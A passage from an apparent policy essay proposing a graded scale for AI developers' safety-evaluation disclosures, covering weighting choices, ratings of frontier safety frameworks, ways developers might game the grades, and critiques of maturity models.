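Weighted scores have a different drawback, which is that the ranking can depend on the choice of weights. In *A MCDM-Based Framework for Quantifying Reproducibility Readiness in Machine Learning Research*, Leščinskaitė, Paulavičius and Filatovas (2026) graded papers on seven criteria, including available data, available code and a clear description of how the model was trained. With equal weights, a paper on network security scored 0.79 and one on detecting advertising trackers scored 0.60. When they gave half the weight to readability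 and the description of training, the scores became 0.68 and 0.75, reversing the order. Random changes of up to 20% in each weight left the rankings mostly unchanged, so the reversal reflects a real difference in priorities.

Their scores correlate somewhat with reproducibility. Of 139 papers, 65 scored high enough to count as ready for reproduction, and an earlier study had labelled 26 of those (40%) reproducible, compared with 11 of the other 74 (15%). Leščinskaitė and colleagues chose the cut-off after trying several on the same papers, so the gap might be smaller on other papers. They also acknowledge that missing code or data can make a rerun impossible however well a paper does on everything else, which a weighted sum can't express.

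Weighted scores already exist for AI companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve of them on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. (Anthropic has since replaced the version they rated.)

| | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Overall |
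|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0% if risk treatment (the safeguards themselves) counted double. AI Lab Watch's rating gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope, because they rate only the commitments in companies' frameworks, while others also count things like published safety research. xAI and Nvidia have identical totals, but xAI's framework contains very little on safeguards.

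In *When One Size Does Not Fit All*, Sprengel and Ulrich reviewed 47 maturity models that grade how far organisations have adopted digital technology. Only about a quarter used explicit weights, and the rest averaged their dimensions equally or reported them separately. Sprengel and Ulrich warn that an equal average can hide a serious weakness. They suggest explicit weights when the setting is complex or the audience has varied priorities, but they haven't tested this advice.

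Safety disclosure meets both conditions, but explicit weights would only partly solve the problem. A high grade on one dimension can still make up for a low grade on another unless the second is weighted heavily. And if customers, regulators and researchers want different things, any single set of weights will suit only some of them. A published profile lets each reader decide what matters, and a minimum for each dimension stops good grades elsewhere from making up for a missing essential. A weighted total would still help a researcher track hundreds of reports over several years, provided the profiles remained available.

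### How developers could game the grades

Developers would have good reason to grade themselves generously, and even people without such a motive misjudge their own work, as the researchers with open-data badges did. Under this scale, a developer can claim level 0 or 1 on its own, and any reader can check the claim against the report. Levels 2 and 3 require an outsider's signature. The developer could still look for a lenient outsider, so someone else should choose, or at least approve, the reviewer.

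The graders can have conflicts of interest too. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in their ranking. They disclose this and publish a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores so that others can dispute them. A grader using the illustrative scale could reasonably do the same, since each test would have only five grades.

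A developer might also document nine harmless results impeccably and omit a worrying tenth. The minimum grades therefore have to apply to every test the developer ran for a given risk. If the developer published a hash of the test list beforehand, the reviewer could spot omissions.

As with STREAM's criteria, a test can be fully documented and still be useless. Suppose the developer replaces its 300 biology questions with 300 about the catalogue numbers of museum specimens. The model gets 60 right, or 20%, with an interval of 15.5% to 24.5%. A reviewer confirms the checkpoint and the score, and an outside team writes 300 similar questions and reaches the same conclusion. The evaluation could get the top grade on every dimension, even though it would provide no information about biological weapons.

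Level 2 guards against this by requiring the reviewer to publish a verdict on the test's relevance. It seems better to award the grade for the checking and print the verdict beside it, as in "2, but the reviewer considers the test irrelevant", than to withhold the grade when the verdict is unfavourable. Withholding it would give developers another reason to seek out reviewers who approve of everything.

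How a regulator combines the grades affects which shortcuts work. If it averages them, a developer can easily raise its score by describing its contract with an outside tester and listing the files it keeps, while leaving the test itself unclear. If only the lowest grade counts, a developer with four dimensions at level 1 and one at level 0 gains nothing by improving the four. Setting a minimum grade for each dimension stops a developer from using easy disclosures to make up for an unclear test, but gives it no reason to exceed the minimum.

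### Disclosure is not safety

A dangerous model with a candid report would get higher grades than a harmless model with a vague one. Ratings of safety frameworks have a similar limitation. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A company can also break its promises. They report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

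A customer who sees "level 3" might assume that the model is safe. To make that mistake less likely, a developer should never publish the grade without the finding. For the biology test, it could write "results independently repeated; ability above the threshold not ruled out".

A voluntary scale could even penalise honesty. The developer that publishes its interval can no longer call its model "below threshold", while a competitor with the same score can stay at level 0 and keep using the phrase. Some customers will notice the competitor's lower grade, but many will read only the headline claim. The level 1 minimum for results is therefore the part of the scale that most needs to be compulsory, and it is also one of the easiest to meet.

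### Small developers

Level 1 mainly takes time to write up, because a developer that ran a test should already know which checkpoint it used and how many questions it asked. In *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams*, Deve (2024) designed a self-assessment of 45 engineering practices, meant for teams to understand and complete within three hours. Filling in five grades should not take longer, though gathering the evidence for them may.

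Level 2 is more of a burden because it requires an expert reviewer's time and a secure way to share the material. A small company that publishes its weights has an advantage, because outsiders can identify the model and rerun public tests without its help. For a small company with a closed model, a shared fund could pay for the reviewer.

The state laws mostly go by revenue, but a small company can build a dangerous model. The scale could instead make the outside check depend on the model's score. If a model answered only 90 of the 300 biology questions correctly, its interval would run from 24.8% to 35.2%, and level 1 might be enough. But this would give developers a new incentive to have their models score badly, and a small developer with little elicitation experience could get a low score by accident. Random checks on low scores would reduce both problems.

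Rich companies don't always produce good documentation. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all scored 18% or less in the ratings of safety frameworks, while G42 scored 24%, perhaps partly because SaferAI had helped it.

### Published criticisms of maturity models

Critics have faulted maturity models for decades, often for lacking evidence. In *A decade of digital maturity models*, Thordsen and Bick (2023) examined 64 publications on models that grade companies' use of digital technology. Only nine offered data showing that companies with higher grades performed better, and five of those nine came from consultancies, which can earn money by helping clients raise their grades. Breitruck's *Why Digital Maturity Models Fail* also identifies practical problems, including unsuitable assessment tools, poor adaptability and too little involvement of the people affected.

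Andersen, Lee and colleagues (2020), who helped develop some of the most cited maturity models of digital government, respond to ten objections to such models in *Ten Misunderstandings about Maturity Models*. Critics say, for example, that governments may chase a benchmark instead of meeting real needs, and that the models assume progress in a straight line and rely on indirect measures. Andersen and colleagues concede that many assessments use self-reported estimates, but argue that critics expect too much. They see a maturity model as a practical aid that is most useful when a technology is new and few examples exist, even though its advice is then highly speculative.

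Frontier AI fits that description, and the defence works well for a developer that wants to improve its own reports. It is less convincing for a regulator, because a scale with legal force needs stronger evidence than advice a company is free to ignore.

The objection to ranking levels along a straight line also applies to the illustrative scale. Reading the questions and rerunning the test catch different errors, and neither is always better. Requiring both for level 3 solves part of the problem. But a university team might test the released product with its own questions, without the developer's cooperation, and produce the most informative evidence. This would not change the developer's grades, because they measure what the developer has disclosed and allowed others to check.

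Designers also have to decide what makes one level higher than another. Deve describes BSIMM, a software-security model that sorts activities by how many companies do them, with the most common at level 1 and the rarest at level 3. Deve's own model relies partly on the same principle, using data from 139 teams. The teams that tried it found it useful but said it didn't fully represent their maturity. Popularity would be a poor guide for safety disclosure, since companies may avoid a practice because it embarrasses them. The illustrative scale instead ranks evidence by who has checked it, but an outsider's approval is only indirect evidence that the check was careful.

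Andersen and colleagues emphasise that what counts as mature also changes over time. A test that was demanding in January may be too easy by December, and a grade for identity becomes misleading once the developer changes the product. Each grade would therefore need a date and a checkpoint identifier, and would lapse after a material update.

Researchers could test the scale by grading a set of model reports at release, repeating the evaluations a year later, and checking whether the conclusions with higher grades held up more often. For closed models, they would need cooperation from the developers, including those with the lowest grades.
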